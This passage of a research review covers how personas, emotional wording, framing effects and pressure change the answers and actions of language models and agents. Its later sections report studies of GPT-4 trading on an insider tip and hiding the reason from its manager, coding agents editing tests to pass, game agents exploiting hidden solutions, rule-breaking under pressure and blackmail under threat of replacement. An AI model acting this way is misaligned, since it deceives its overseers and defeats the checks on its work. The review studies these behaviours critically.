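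Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers picked the best role for each question after seeing the results. But the best of 162 attempts will often be right by luck, so this doesn't show that each question has a role that suits it. When the researchers tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than choosing at random.

Assigning a role seems to change what models write more than rewording the prompt does. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas and, as a control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases for every model and dataset. The control is useful, but the paraphrases are bound to resemble one another more than personas that include genders, sexual orientations and jobs. Some of the variation also came from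 personas that made the answers worse.

Some of that variation comes from details that should be irrelevant. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that expert personas often helped or made no difference and occasionally did harm. It also reports that details such as a name or a colour frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. A developer who adds such details to an assistant's persona may therefore make it less accurate.

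### Accuracy or style?

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, argue that studies of assigned roles disagree partly because they measure different things. They wrote personas at three lengths and tested six models. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest.

Personas did better on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that another language model scores out of 10. The longest personas raised the score for extracting information by 0.65 and for science questions by 0.60, but lowered the score for coding by 0.65. MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so one or two answers could account for changes of this size. In one maths example, adding a persona led the model to miscount the possible rolls of two dice, which cut its score from 9 to 1.5.

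In another example, the judge preferred a more structured email. The task was to draft an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. Without a persona, the model wrote a short, polite request and scored 7. With a writing persona, it added a subject line and a numbered list of points to comment on, and scored 9. Many people would prefer the second email, but the user could have asked for a subject line and a list directly.

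Hu and colleagues also compared expert personas with random ones. This is similar to a neutral-sentence control, which most emotional-prompt studies lack. Ordinary assistant models generally did better with the persona that matched the task. Two models trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning scored higher on reasoning, coding and science with almost any persona, and the matching one had little or no advantage. The extra text seems to have helped those models more than the expertise it described.

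Assigning a model an expert role can also make its answer worse for the reader. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) finds that expert roles add depth and length but reduce clarity and directness, and links the added depth more to style than to better facts. A patient who asks a model to answer as a surgeon may get more terminology and caveats than she can use.

She would probably do better to describe herself. In a 2025 handout, Anthropic, Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller suggest asking for an explanation of rainbows from "an experienced science teacher speaking to a bright 10-year-old". This combines a role with an audience, and the child's age alone may be enough to set the level of the explanation. Removing the teacher from the prompt would show whether the role helps.

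### Praise, pressure and partnership

Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, come closest to testing whether it helps to treat a model as a colleague. They based prompts on seven of the workplace influence tactics in an established questionnaire. The prompts included flattery ("I really admire your skill in coding"), an appeal to friendship, an offer of credit, a logical case for the task's importance and a threat of "very negative consequences". The neutral prompt only asked for a solution.

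Five open models, mostly from the Llama family, attempted 1,055 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 485 real software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. On the puzzles, none of the friendly or persuasive prompts made the code significantly more likely to work. Two versions of the threat made the code less likely to work and led to more security warnings. The effects were small, at most 0.25 to 0.30 standard deviations. On the repairs, no prompt significantly changed how often the code worked.

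Length alone probably doesn't explain the harm from threats, because the friendly prompts were also much longer than the neutral one. But each tactic had only one wording per set of tasks, apart from the two threats, which were nearly identical. The threats also demanded work "to the highest possible standard", which could have changed how the models approached the puzzles.

Deaconu and colleagues left out collaboration and consultation, the two tactics most relevant to partnership, because they worried that a model would stop and wait for input instead of finishing the code. In the questionnaire, collaboration means offering help or resources, and consultation means asking the other person for suggestions. A meta-analysis by Lee and colleagues links both tactics to better results among people, so they would have been interesting to test.

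OpenAI's guide discusses "collaboration style", but mostly means practical instructions, such as when to ask a question and when to make an assumption. One sample prompt begins "You are a capable collaborator", followed by an instruction to seek clarification only if the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk. If this prompt improved a model's work, the improvement could come entirely from the instructions rather than the word "collaborator".

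Published tests of collaborative wording on its own are hard to find. An experiment could use these four prompts:

| | No working instruction | Working instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Write this function. | Write this function. Ask me if the specification is ambiguous. |
| Partnership | Let's write this function together. | Let's write this function together. Ask me if the specification is ambiguous. |

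The difference between the rows is the effect of partnership, and the difference between the columns is the effect of the instruction. Like a trial of emotional sentences, this one would need several wordings in each cell and thousands of tasks. Some of the specifications should be ambiguous, so that asking a question is sometimes the right response. The researcher should also count unfinished functions separately, since a model might reasonably respond to "together" by writing half of the function and handing it back.

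### Rejection over a whole conversation

A single friendly or hostile sentence may matter less than how a user responds over several turns. In the chat logs that *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines, real users' later messages often contain negative feedback and seldom contain praise.

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models from seven families factual questions, ordinary requests and impossible number puzzles, and kept rejecting every answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the distress expressed in each reply from 0 to 10. A mild apology scored 1 or 2, and an incoherent breakdown scored 9 or 10.

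Google's Gemma 3 27B scored at least 5 in over 70% of the eight-turn conversations. Its average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. In one reply, it wrote that it was "clearly failing spectacularly". Replies from Google's Gemini models also became harshly self-critical, though they stayed coherent. Models from the Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo families reached a score of at least 5 less than 1% of the time.

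The eight-turn conversations used only neutral rejections, so Gemma gave these replies without being insulted. The difference between model families seems to come from post-training. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress when continuing partly written replies. Post-training increased that distress in Gemma and reduced it in the other two.

Soligo and colleagues also tried reassuring Gemma by telling it at the start that it was naturally calm and adding encouragement to each rejection. In three-turn conversations, the average distress score fell from 4.3 to 2, although 10.5% of replies still scored at least 5. This is one of the clearer effects of supportive wording on a model, but the scores measured how distressed the replies sounded. The puzzles had no solution, so the experiment couldn't test whether reassurance made Gemma more accurate.

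The reassurance also contained information about the puzzle. One message, "whether you find a solution or prove it's impossible, both are wins!", implied that the puzzle might be impossible and that the model could stop looking for an answer. A fairer test of kindness would give the same hint in a warm message and a cold one.

Training worked better than reassurance. The researchers trained Gemma to prefer the calm reply in 280 pairs of distressed and calm replies to number puzzles. Across all their tests, the share of replies scoring at least 5 fell from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss on the maths, science and reasoning benchmarks they tried. Signs of negative emotion in the model's activations also fell, which suggests that the training changed more than the model's vocabulary.

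*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) added control conversations with similar tasks and the same number of turns, but without the treatment meant to frustrate Gemma. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the frustration in Gemma's final reply in each conversation from 0 to 10.

| Conversation | Rejections | Frustration | Frustration in matched conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
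| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.83 | 3.08 |
| Ordinary requests | 4 | 4.58 | 0.33 |
| Dismissive user who keeps changing the goal | 7 | 3.17 | 1.00 |
| Distressed user in a crisis | 0 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

Each row covers only 12 scenarios, but rejection clearly raised the scores. Gemma sounded fairly frustrated by the impossible puzzles even when nobody rejected its answers, so failure itself may account for part of the first score. The dismissive user produced less frustration than four plain rejections of ordinary requests, but the tasks differed, so this doesn't mean dismissiveness is harmless.

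The frustration score fell to nearly zero after one neutral message. Rejection made Gemma more likely to break rules, but no worse at correcting errors in arithmetic. A model can therefore sound distressed without becoming less accurate at every later task.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of tone, because being told "No, that's wrong" also gives the model a reason to change its answer. If the answer was right, even a kind rejection could lead the model to replace it with a wrong one. A researcher could isolate tone by using problems that have solutions, rejecting only wrong answers and giving the same correction each time. Half the conversations would say "Good try, but you forgot to carry the 1" and the other half "Useless. You forgot to carry the 1". Any difference in the next answer would then be due to the tone.

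## Do mood and wording shift a model's judgements as they shift people's?

Many of the questions people ask a model have no single right answer. Two sensible advisers could disagree, for example, about whether a shopkeeper should sue a supplier. Researchers can still check whether the model's advice changes when only the wording or mood of the prompt does. Psychologists have run such experiments on people for decades, so researchers can compare the model's results with theirs.

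### Lives saved and lives lost

In the best-known example (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), officials must choose between two programmes to fight a disease that will kill 600 people if they do nothing.

| Wording | Safe programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is |
| Loss | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do |

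On average the gamble saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people, the same number as the safe programme. If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two rows describe the same programmes. Yet 72% of people chose the safe programme with the gain wording and only 22% with the loss wording. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory explains this by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and accept it when choosing between losses.

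In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) found that GPT-3's choices between gambles also depended on whether the options involved gains or losses. GPT-3 showed three of the six human biases they tested, including this one. They also gave it 12 classic puzzles, and every answer was either correct or a mistake that people commonly make. But these puzzles had probably appeared in its training data, and when the four cards in one puzzle were listed in a different order, GPT-3's answer changed from correct to wrong.

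Recent tests therefore use new scenarios. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) kept the arithmetic of the disease problem but added versions about a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire. Each topic appeared in both wordings. In some runs, the model could first read up to four of seven cards with more details about the options. The gaps below are in percentage points.

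| Model | Chose safe option, gain wording | Chose safe option, loss wording | Gap | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

Without cards, all six models shifted in the same direction as people, and four had a larger gap than the 50 points in the 1981 experiment. Memory of the famous outbreak problem can't fully explain this, because that problem supplied only a quarter of the choices and could have produced a gap of at most 25 points by itself. Paraphrasing the scenarios also changed the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

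The smaller gaps with cards are harder to interpret, because most of the added details counted against the gamble. A model that gambled under the loss wording might have stopped because the details gave it reasons to, while remaining just as sensitive to wording. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak described as "400 people will die for certain". These models may have recognised the textbook problem or responded to the mention of deaths.

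The two wordings may also not be quite equivalent. "200 people are saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and someone could reasonably take it to mean at least 200. The safe option would then be better under the gain wording, so choosing it more often wouldn't be a mistake.

Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students. When students decided after opening at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time with gain wording and 49% with loss wording. But the students saw each topic in only one wording and always saw the gains first, so this gap can't be compared directly with the models'.

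### Does reasoning remove the effect?

The six models in the table answered without reasoning first. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people and reported that reasoning models are insensitive to gain-loss framing, while conversational models are more sensitive to it than people are.

However, Ge and colleagues changed the outcomes as well as the wording. In one problem, the model chooses between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain 3,500. In the "loss" version, it chooses between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. The gamble wins or loses 4,000 on average, so someone who wants the best average result should gamble in the first version and accept the certain loss in the second. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it switches in this way. Their result is good evidence that reasoning models compare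 averages reliably, but not that these models would give the same answer to two descriptions of one outcome.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, did hold the outcome fixed. For example, the shopkeeper could tell a model that her claim against the supplier has a 60% chance of succeeding, or a 40% chance of not succeeding. The researchers wrote 240 scenarios like this about health, money, careers and legal rights, and seven models advised "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Changing the wording changed the advice in 32.4% of cases, but switched it between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording.

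Reasoning models showed the effect too. The advice changed in 33% of cases for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63% for GPT-4o-mini. Random variation can't explain most of these changes. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeating the same wording changed the advice 7% of the time, compared with 34% for switching wordings.

Loss wording made these models more cautious, whereas in the disease problem it made them gamble. The two results are compatible because the loss wording makes the safe option sound bad in the disease problem but makes the risky action sound bad here. The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people would have changed their minds as often.

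Stating both probabilities reduced the rate of change to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. Telling the models to ignore the wording reduced it only to 22.8%. The shopkeeper would do better to write "a 60% chance of succeeding and a 40% chance of not succeeding" than to ask for an unbiased answer.

### Anxious text and anxious answers

Anxiety can make people rely more on stereotypes. *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023) tested whether anxious text does the same to models. The researchers first gave twelve models a 21-item anxiety questionnaire, with statements such as "I feel agonized over my problems" and answers from "almost never" to "almost always". Only six gave reasonably stable answers when the researchers rephrased the statements and reordered the options.

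GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote texts of about 100 words, some describing anxiety about something and others describing a familiar fact. All six models scored higher on the questionnaire after an anxious text than after a neutral one.

To measure bias, the researchers asked questions that the prompt didn't give enough information to answer. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model must say which of them is uncomfortable using the phone. The unbiased answer is that nobody can tell. Anxious texts increased biased answers compared with no text, but neutral texts increased them by about as much. Texts that produced higher anxiety scores were also associated with slightly more bias, though not in GPT-4 or Claude 1, whose training data may have included the questions.

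Coda-Forno and colleagues' claim that an anxious prompt has a "strong influence" on behaviour seems overstated. Much of the effect came from having any text before the question. The test also counts "the grandson" as a biased answer, although that answer goes against the stereotype. It therefore measures willingness to guess as well as prejudice, and a long preamble might make a model guess more for reasons unrelated to anxiety.

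An earlier version of the paper was titled *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*. Exploration means trying less familiar options instead of the one that has given the best rewards so far. The later version covers a wider range of models but reports no exploration results, so the claim about bias has broader support.

The questionnaire raises another problem. People can answer its items by remembering how they have felt over time. Coda-Forno and colleagues used the version that measures trait anxiety, a lasting tendency that a paragraph of text should hardly affect. The models' scores changed anyway, which suggests that their answers followed the text in the prompt. "Almost always" is a natural continuation of a passage in which the speaker has just described being terrified, so the score may show only that the model kept the character consistent.

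Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4's anxiety scores rose after it read traumatic stories and fell partway back after relaxation exercises. The same doubt applies here, because the exercises added calm text to the prompt, and a model that only matched its answers to the text would produce the same pattern.

In ordinary use, the anxious text usually comes from the user. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* examines advice to patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel that does not always need treatment. Some patients feared a rupture and others feared the treatment. Gemini 3 Pro opened with empathy in 85% of its replies to the first group and 40% of those to the second. It gave its recommendation within the first 50 characters in 4.5% of replies to the first group and 30% of those to the second. GPT-5.4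 showed almost no empathy to either group, but cited guidelines more often to patients who feared a rupture.

These patients' fears also indicate what they want. A doctor might reasonably give different advice to somebody who dreads surgery, so even a change in the recommendation wouldn't necessarily show bias. A researcher could isolate mood by keeping the fear the same and varying only how strongly the patient expresses it.

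Social cues can affect whether models comply, as well as their tone. Meincke and colleagues reported in 2025 that classic persuasion techniques make models more likely to agree to requests.

### Cooperation and punishment

Economic games test judgement with points or money at stake. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. For example, the shopkeeper and a competitor can each keep prices up or undercut the other. Each earns more by undercutting, whatever the other does, but if both undercut, both earn less than if neither had. The payoffs are the same whether the story calls the other player a rival or an old friend.

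People play the same game differently when it is presented as a Wall Street venture rather than a community project. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested whether models respond more to the payoffs or to the story around the game, and found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 adjusted to both. As with the patients' fears, some of this may be sensible, because the word "friend" suggests that the players will meet again, even if the payoffs don't include that.

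Models' default behaviour differs from people's, though. Van Duijn and colleagues report that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as the typical human player in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which compares published studies, finds that models are generally fairer or more cooperative than people, or play closer to what game theory predicts. They do worse than people in games where both players must settle on the same option but prefer different ones.

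Mozikov and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 emotions to act on in bargaining and cooperation games. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, GPT-3.5 behaved much like people, especially when bargaining, while GPT-4 was "hyper-rational". The human results came from earlier studies rather than a matched experiment, so small differences in the instructions could have affected the comparison.

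Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, ran a much larger test with 1,159 people and four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. One player divides 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points can then give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the first player's share to nothing. The researchers varied the split from 15:15 to 20:10 and asked observers to rate their emotions before and after deciding.

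Like people, the models punished unfair splits more than fair ones, but they punished far more often overall. People punished more as the split became more unfair, whereas the models' rate jumped as soon as the split reached 16:14 and then stayed roughly level. Higher costs deterred people more than they deterred the models, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

The human players responded to the cost even though each point was worth only 0.01 yuan to them, so a model might also respond to it despite having no use for points.

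Among unfair splits, more negative emotion ratings went with more punishment. The correlation between the pleasantness of the reported emotion and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, but only −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5. Asking for the ratings also increased punishment, by more in GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models than in people, and by about the same amount in o3-mini as in people.

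Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use emotion to guide decisions, and that their experiment rules out a pattern inherited from the training text. The experiment shows that asking for ratings affects choices, but not that an emotion-like state is responsible. A model that has just written a very negative rating may punish because, in human writing, people who say they are outraged tend to act on it. The model could also take the request for ratings as a sign that the split deserves a strong reaction.

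As a control for this, the researchers had some people solve a maths problem on the same grid instead of rating their emotions. These people punished less than those who gave ratings. The tests on models needed a similar control, and another that asked the models to rate how unfair the split was without mentioning feelings.

### Judging or imitating?

A model's answer may change because the model weighs the options differently, which would be a shift in judgement, or because it predicts how a certain kind of person would answer, which would be imitation. Imitation is clearest when the prompt asks for it. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, GPT-4 wrote more negative messages when told to mimic an anxious person, which shows only that it can follow the instruction.

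In Liu and colleagues' experiment, each simulated player had a persona copied from one of the human participants, including age, gender and scores for traits such as sensitivity to injustice. The models resembled people less when the researchers removed the personas, so some of the similarity came from the personas.

Framing prompts don't describe a person to imitate, but a model could still answer as participants in such experiments usually do. To test this, a researcher could ask "Which programme would you choose?" in some chats and "Which programme would most people choose?" in others, using both wordings of the problem with each question. If only the answer to the second question changed with the wording, the model would predict the human bias without showing it. If both answers changed equally, the model might still be imitating people, and the researcher could add "Choose as an actuary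 who compares average outcomes". If the wording then stopped affecting the model's answers, that would suggest it could compare the averages, so an inability to do the arithmetic would not explain the earlier shift.

For anxiety, she could present the frightening text as a stranger's diary and have the model fill in the questionnaire twice, once for the stranger and once for itself. If only the stranger's score rose, that would suggest the model distinguishes the stranger from itself. If both scores rose, she still couldn't treat the model's own score as a measure of its state. Steering is a cleaner test because it adds no frightened character to the prompt. Steering with emotion vectors changed Claude's preferences between activities, and the same method could test whether an "afraid" direction changes answers to the disease problem or the question about the grandfather.

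## Does pressure make AI agents break rules?

An agent is a model that can act through tools, such as a web browser, a payment system or a coding terminal. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses what to do next, often dozens of times before it finishes. Pressure can therefore come from difficulties an agent runs into during the task, whereas a model answering a single question faces only the pressure already in its prompt.

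An agent can be under pressure from words about stakes, repeated failure or conflicting goals. These often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them causes an agent to break a rule. Suppose the shopkeeper asks an agent to buy a freezer, but only from an approved supplier. She might frame the stakes by adding "I'll lose the shop if this goes wrong". The supplier's website might crash three times, so the agent fails repeatedly. Or the supplier might be unable to deliver until Monday when she needs the freezer by Saturday, so the agent can't both follow the rule and meet the deadline.

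*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) uses "agentic pressure" to mean the tension that builds as an agent runs out of permitted ways to finish its task. The paper treats this pressure as a property of the agent's situation, not as a psychological state.

### The trading agent

An early experiment on agents under pressure was *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn. They had GPT-4 play an investment manager at a simulated company, under pressure to perform. GPT-4 received an insider tip, traded on it illegally and then hid the reason for the trade from its own manager. Strong prohibitions in the system prompt reduced the deception but did not eliminate it, according to Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*

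Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, notes that some versions of the instructions encouraged profit and others strongly discouraged insider trading. GPT-4's probability of making the trade changed substantially between them, although the tip and the pressure to perform remained.

Shkolnikov argues that the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 had a deceptive goal of its own, because the prompt supplied the role and the objective. He rebuilt the reporting stage with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt asked whether non-public information had arrived before the merger announcement, and he measured how strongly each model preferred the false answer, "No". When the manager didn't already know about the tip, this preference was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen than when the manager did. So whether a lie could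 mislead someone affected the models' answers, but nearly all of the effect came from positively worded questions.

He also compared a motive for lying with an instruction to lie. One prompt told the model to protect its gains and warned that it would lose them if it named a non-public source. A second prompt added an instruction to present the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this instruction increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen.

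### Coding tasks that an honest agent can't pass

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested how pressure affects agents that write code. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan for this experiment before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick whichever comparison looks best.

The researchers wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, the specification for a temperature converter gives the correct formula, which turns 100°C into 212°F, but one test requires 210. The researchers told the agent to follow the specification and not to change the test file, and said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. An agent cheated if it edited the test file or changed its own code to pass the faulty test.

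Five models attempted all 20 tasks at three levels of pressure: none, a history of repeated failure and criticism, and a threat of shutdown. In half the episodes, the prompt also included a notice that a human auditor would review every file change. There were 600 episodes in total.

| Model | Episodes with cheating | Edited the test file | Changed its code to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | 0 | 0 |
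| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 0 | 103 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 18 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 9 | 69 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the pressure. The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 episodes, regardless of the prompt's wording about failure or shutdown.

In the registered analysis, pressure multiplied the odds of cheating by 1.76 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 3.07, p = 0.046), and the auditor's presence multiplied them by 0.60 (0.35 to 1.02, p = 0.060). Ozer and Nti had registered four hypotheses, so they used the Holm correction, which accounts for the greater chance of a false positive when testing several hypotheses. The other two hypotheses passed easily, but the adjusted p-values for pressure and the auditor were both 0.093, so neither effect is significant at the 5% level. The registered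 results therefore don't establish that pressure increases cheating, though they don't rule out a substantial effect.

One registered hypothesis that did pass concerns the gap between what models say and what they do. Earlier in the study, the same models read about workplace dilemmas and chose between an honest option and a shortcut. GPT-5.6 never chose the shortcut in 200 dilemmas, but later cheated in 86% of the coding episodes. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Miles Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models acted unethically under pressure to meet performance targets and afterwards judged their own actions unethical.

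In the earlier part of Ozer and Nti's study, seven models chose between smaller rewards today and larger ones later, such as $11 now or $30 in a week. A sentence about being under pressure raised their measured impatience 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation, but 12.6-fold when it came after they had already answered the questions. Ozer and Nti suggest that the models took the repeated questions as a request for different answers. This is a reason to be careful when interpreting the effects of pressure added mid-conversation, because an agent that receives a second message after a failure could react the same way even if the message contained no pressure.

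### Failure, shutdown and an auditor

The registered test combined the two kinds of pressure, but Ozer and Nti separated them in an exploratory analysis. The three models that cheated did so in 68% of episodes without pressure (81 of 120), 86% after repeated failure and criticism (103 of 120), and 67% under the shutdown threat (80 of 120).

This is the study's best evidence that failure matters, but the researchers made the comparison after seeing the registered results and did not correct it for multiple testing. It also covers only three models and 20 tasks, so it needs repeating on new ones. Each model attempted each task only once in each condition, so the history of failure apparently came from the prompt, not from the agent's own earlier attempts. The agents themselves experienced failure through a test they couldn't honestly pass, which was present at every level of pressure.

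Ozer and Nti suggest that a shutdown threat may signal a test, whereas criticism resembles ordinary work. If so, evaluation awareness could have cancelled out any effect of the threat. They found no reliable way to measure evaluation awareness, so this remains a guess.

The effect of the auditor also varied between models. After finishing the registered experiment, Ozer and Nti tested two more models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3, in an exploratory extension. The table shows how often each model cheated.

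| Model | No mention of an auditor | Auditor reviews every change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Kimi K3 (extension) | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (extension) | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 was the only registered model that clearly cheated less when told about the auditor. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the share of cheating episodes that included reasoning about whether somebody would notice rose from 18% to 53% and from 17% to 62%, respectively. In one episode, Qwen edited the test file and reasoned that a human auditor would understand why the fix was necessary.

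The agents that cheated differed in how clearly they told the user about the contradiction. GPT-5.6 and xAI's Grok 4.7 judged the transcripts, including GPT-5.6's own, and agreed that in 97% of the cheating episodes the agent had recognised the contradiction while reasoning. Kimi explained it clearly to the user in 70 of its 83 cheating episodes and asked the team to correct the test. Gemini explained it clearly in none of its 120. Kimi's reports make the code easy to repair, but a user who reads Gemini's may not know that anything is wrong.

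### Threats and rewards in games

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) also found that threats had little effect. The researchers had five models, from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi families, play Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. Each model had access to files where the researchers had planted a hidden solution and the game's source code, which contained an exploitable bug. A program recorded whether the model read the solution or used the bug, so nobody had to judge whether it had cheated.

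The prompts had three levels of stress. The low-stress prompts told the model to win. The high-stress prompts added rewards for winning and punishment for losing, and the existential prompts told the model that another would replace it if it lost or played too slowly. Each model played each game ten times at each level, with three different wordings of each prompt.

Roth and colleagues report that stress had only a marginal effect, and that Claude and Gemini cheated less under higher stress. This is a little surprising because the stressful prompts also called for a win in few turns. Looking through the files didn't count as a turn, so these prompts gave the models a practical reason to cheat as well as a threat.

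With ten games per combination, each model played only 30 games at each stress level. If a model cheated in about half of them, the margin of error on the difference between two levels would be about 25 percentage points. Combining all five models narrows this to about 11. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate effect in one model, but it would probably have detected an 18-point rise shared by all five, like the one Ozer and Nti found for failure and criticism.

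Making the games harder had a clearer effect: in most models and games, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. The researchers raised the difficulty by reducing the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, adding disks to Tower of Hanoi and shuffling the 15-puzzle more thoroughly. In one Wordle game with two guesses, a model read the source code, found that the game filled in the missing letters of a short guess from the secret word, and decided to exploit this.

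Unlike a threat, which changes only what the prompt says about losing, difficulty changes the agent's actual chance of winning. But a model that expects to lose if it plays honestly may also search the files more thoroughly and find more ways to cheat. The prompts in this experiment also didn't always forbid reading other files, so some of what the program recorded may have been curiosity.

In a separate experiment, three of the models played series of ten Wordle games and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, but once they had used it, they nearly always used it again. This doesn't necessarily mean that pressure was building up, because knowing where to find the answer would make every later game easier to win.

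### Threats of replacement

A threat may have more effect if the agent discovers it while working and can stop it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave models a simulated office job in which they could face replacement. Ozer and Nti cite the study as showing that models took harmful actions such as blackmail under that threat, and Okamoto and colleagues cite it as showing harmful insider behaviour when goals conflict.

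Replacing an agent can both threaten it and conflict with its goals. If a company plans to replace an agent with a system that will abandon the agent's current project, the agent may act to protect itself or the project. A researcher could separate these motives by telling the agent in one version of the test that its successor will continue the same work, and in another that the company is keeping the agent but abandoning the project. Harmful behaviour would suggest that the cause is the threat in the first version and the conflict of goals in the second.

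Jiang and Tang object that studies like this often use fictional situations without the stakes of real deployment. A model's awareness that it is being tested could also distort the results, as in the blackmail tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sorting the runs by whether the model called the scenario real wouldn't fully solve this, because whatever makes a run seem real to the model might also affect its behavior.

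### When following the rule means failing the task

Jiang and Tang created conflicts between a rule and a task more systematically, using 1,000 scenarios involving travel planning, software tools, websites and medical emergencies. In one, a traveller must reach Tokyo by 09:00, and the rules forbid flying. The agent searches for trains, retries several times and learns that the fastest one arrives five hours late. Under high pressure, it decides to book a flight "as an exception". In the low-pressure version, which has the same conflict but no urgent wording, it declines to book one.

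The researchers measured the share of rules each agent followed and the share of tasks it completed. A task counted as complete even if the agent broke a rule to finish it. For impossible tasks, a refusal with a good explanation also counted as completion.

| Model | Rules followed: low / high pressure | Tasks completed: low / high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% / 55% | 61% / 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% / 47% | 66% / 59% |
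| Llama-3-70B | 43% / 40% | 48% / 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% / 33% | 12% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% / 32% | 13% / 9% |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents strategically give up safety to complete more tasks. GPT-4o fits this description, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rule-following fell the most, also completed fewer tasks, so some of its violations may have been ordinary mistakes in a harder situation.

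The paper also claims that better reasoning makes the fall in rule-following under pressure worse. Asking GPT-4o to check its plan for violations increased the fall from 16.6 to 18.0 points, but the same step reduced it from 13.0 to 12.2 in Qwen3-32B. These changes are very small, and the paper gives no margins of error, so they are weak evidence either way.

Jiang and Tang acknowledge that the pressure in these scenarios came partly from wording. They tried to reduce the pressure by having one call to the model condense the user's messages and the error reports into a plain summary, which another call used to plan the next step. This shrank the drop in rule-following from 22.4 to 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 16.6 to 14.6 for GPT-4o. The summary removed both emotional language and the details of repeated failures, so the improvement doesn't show which had caused the violations.

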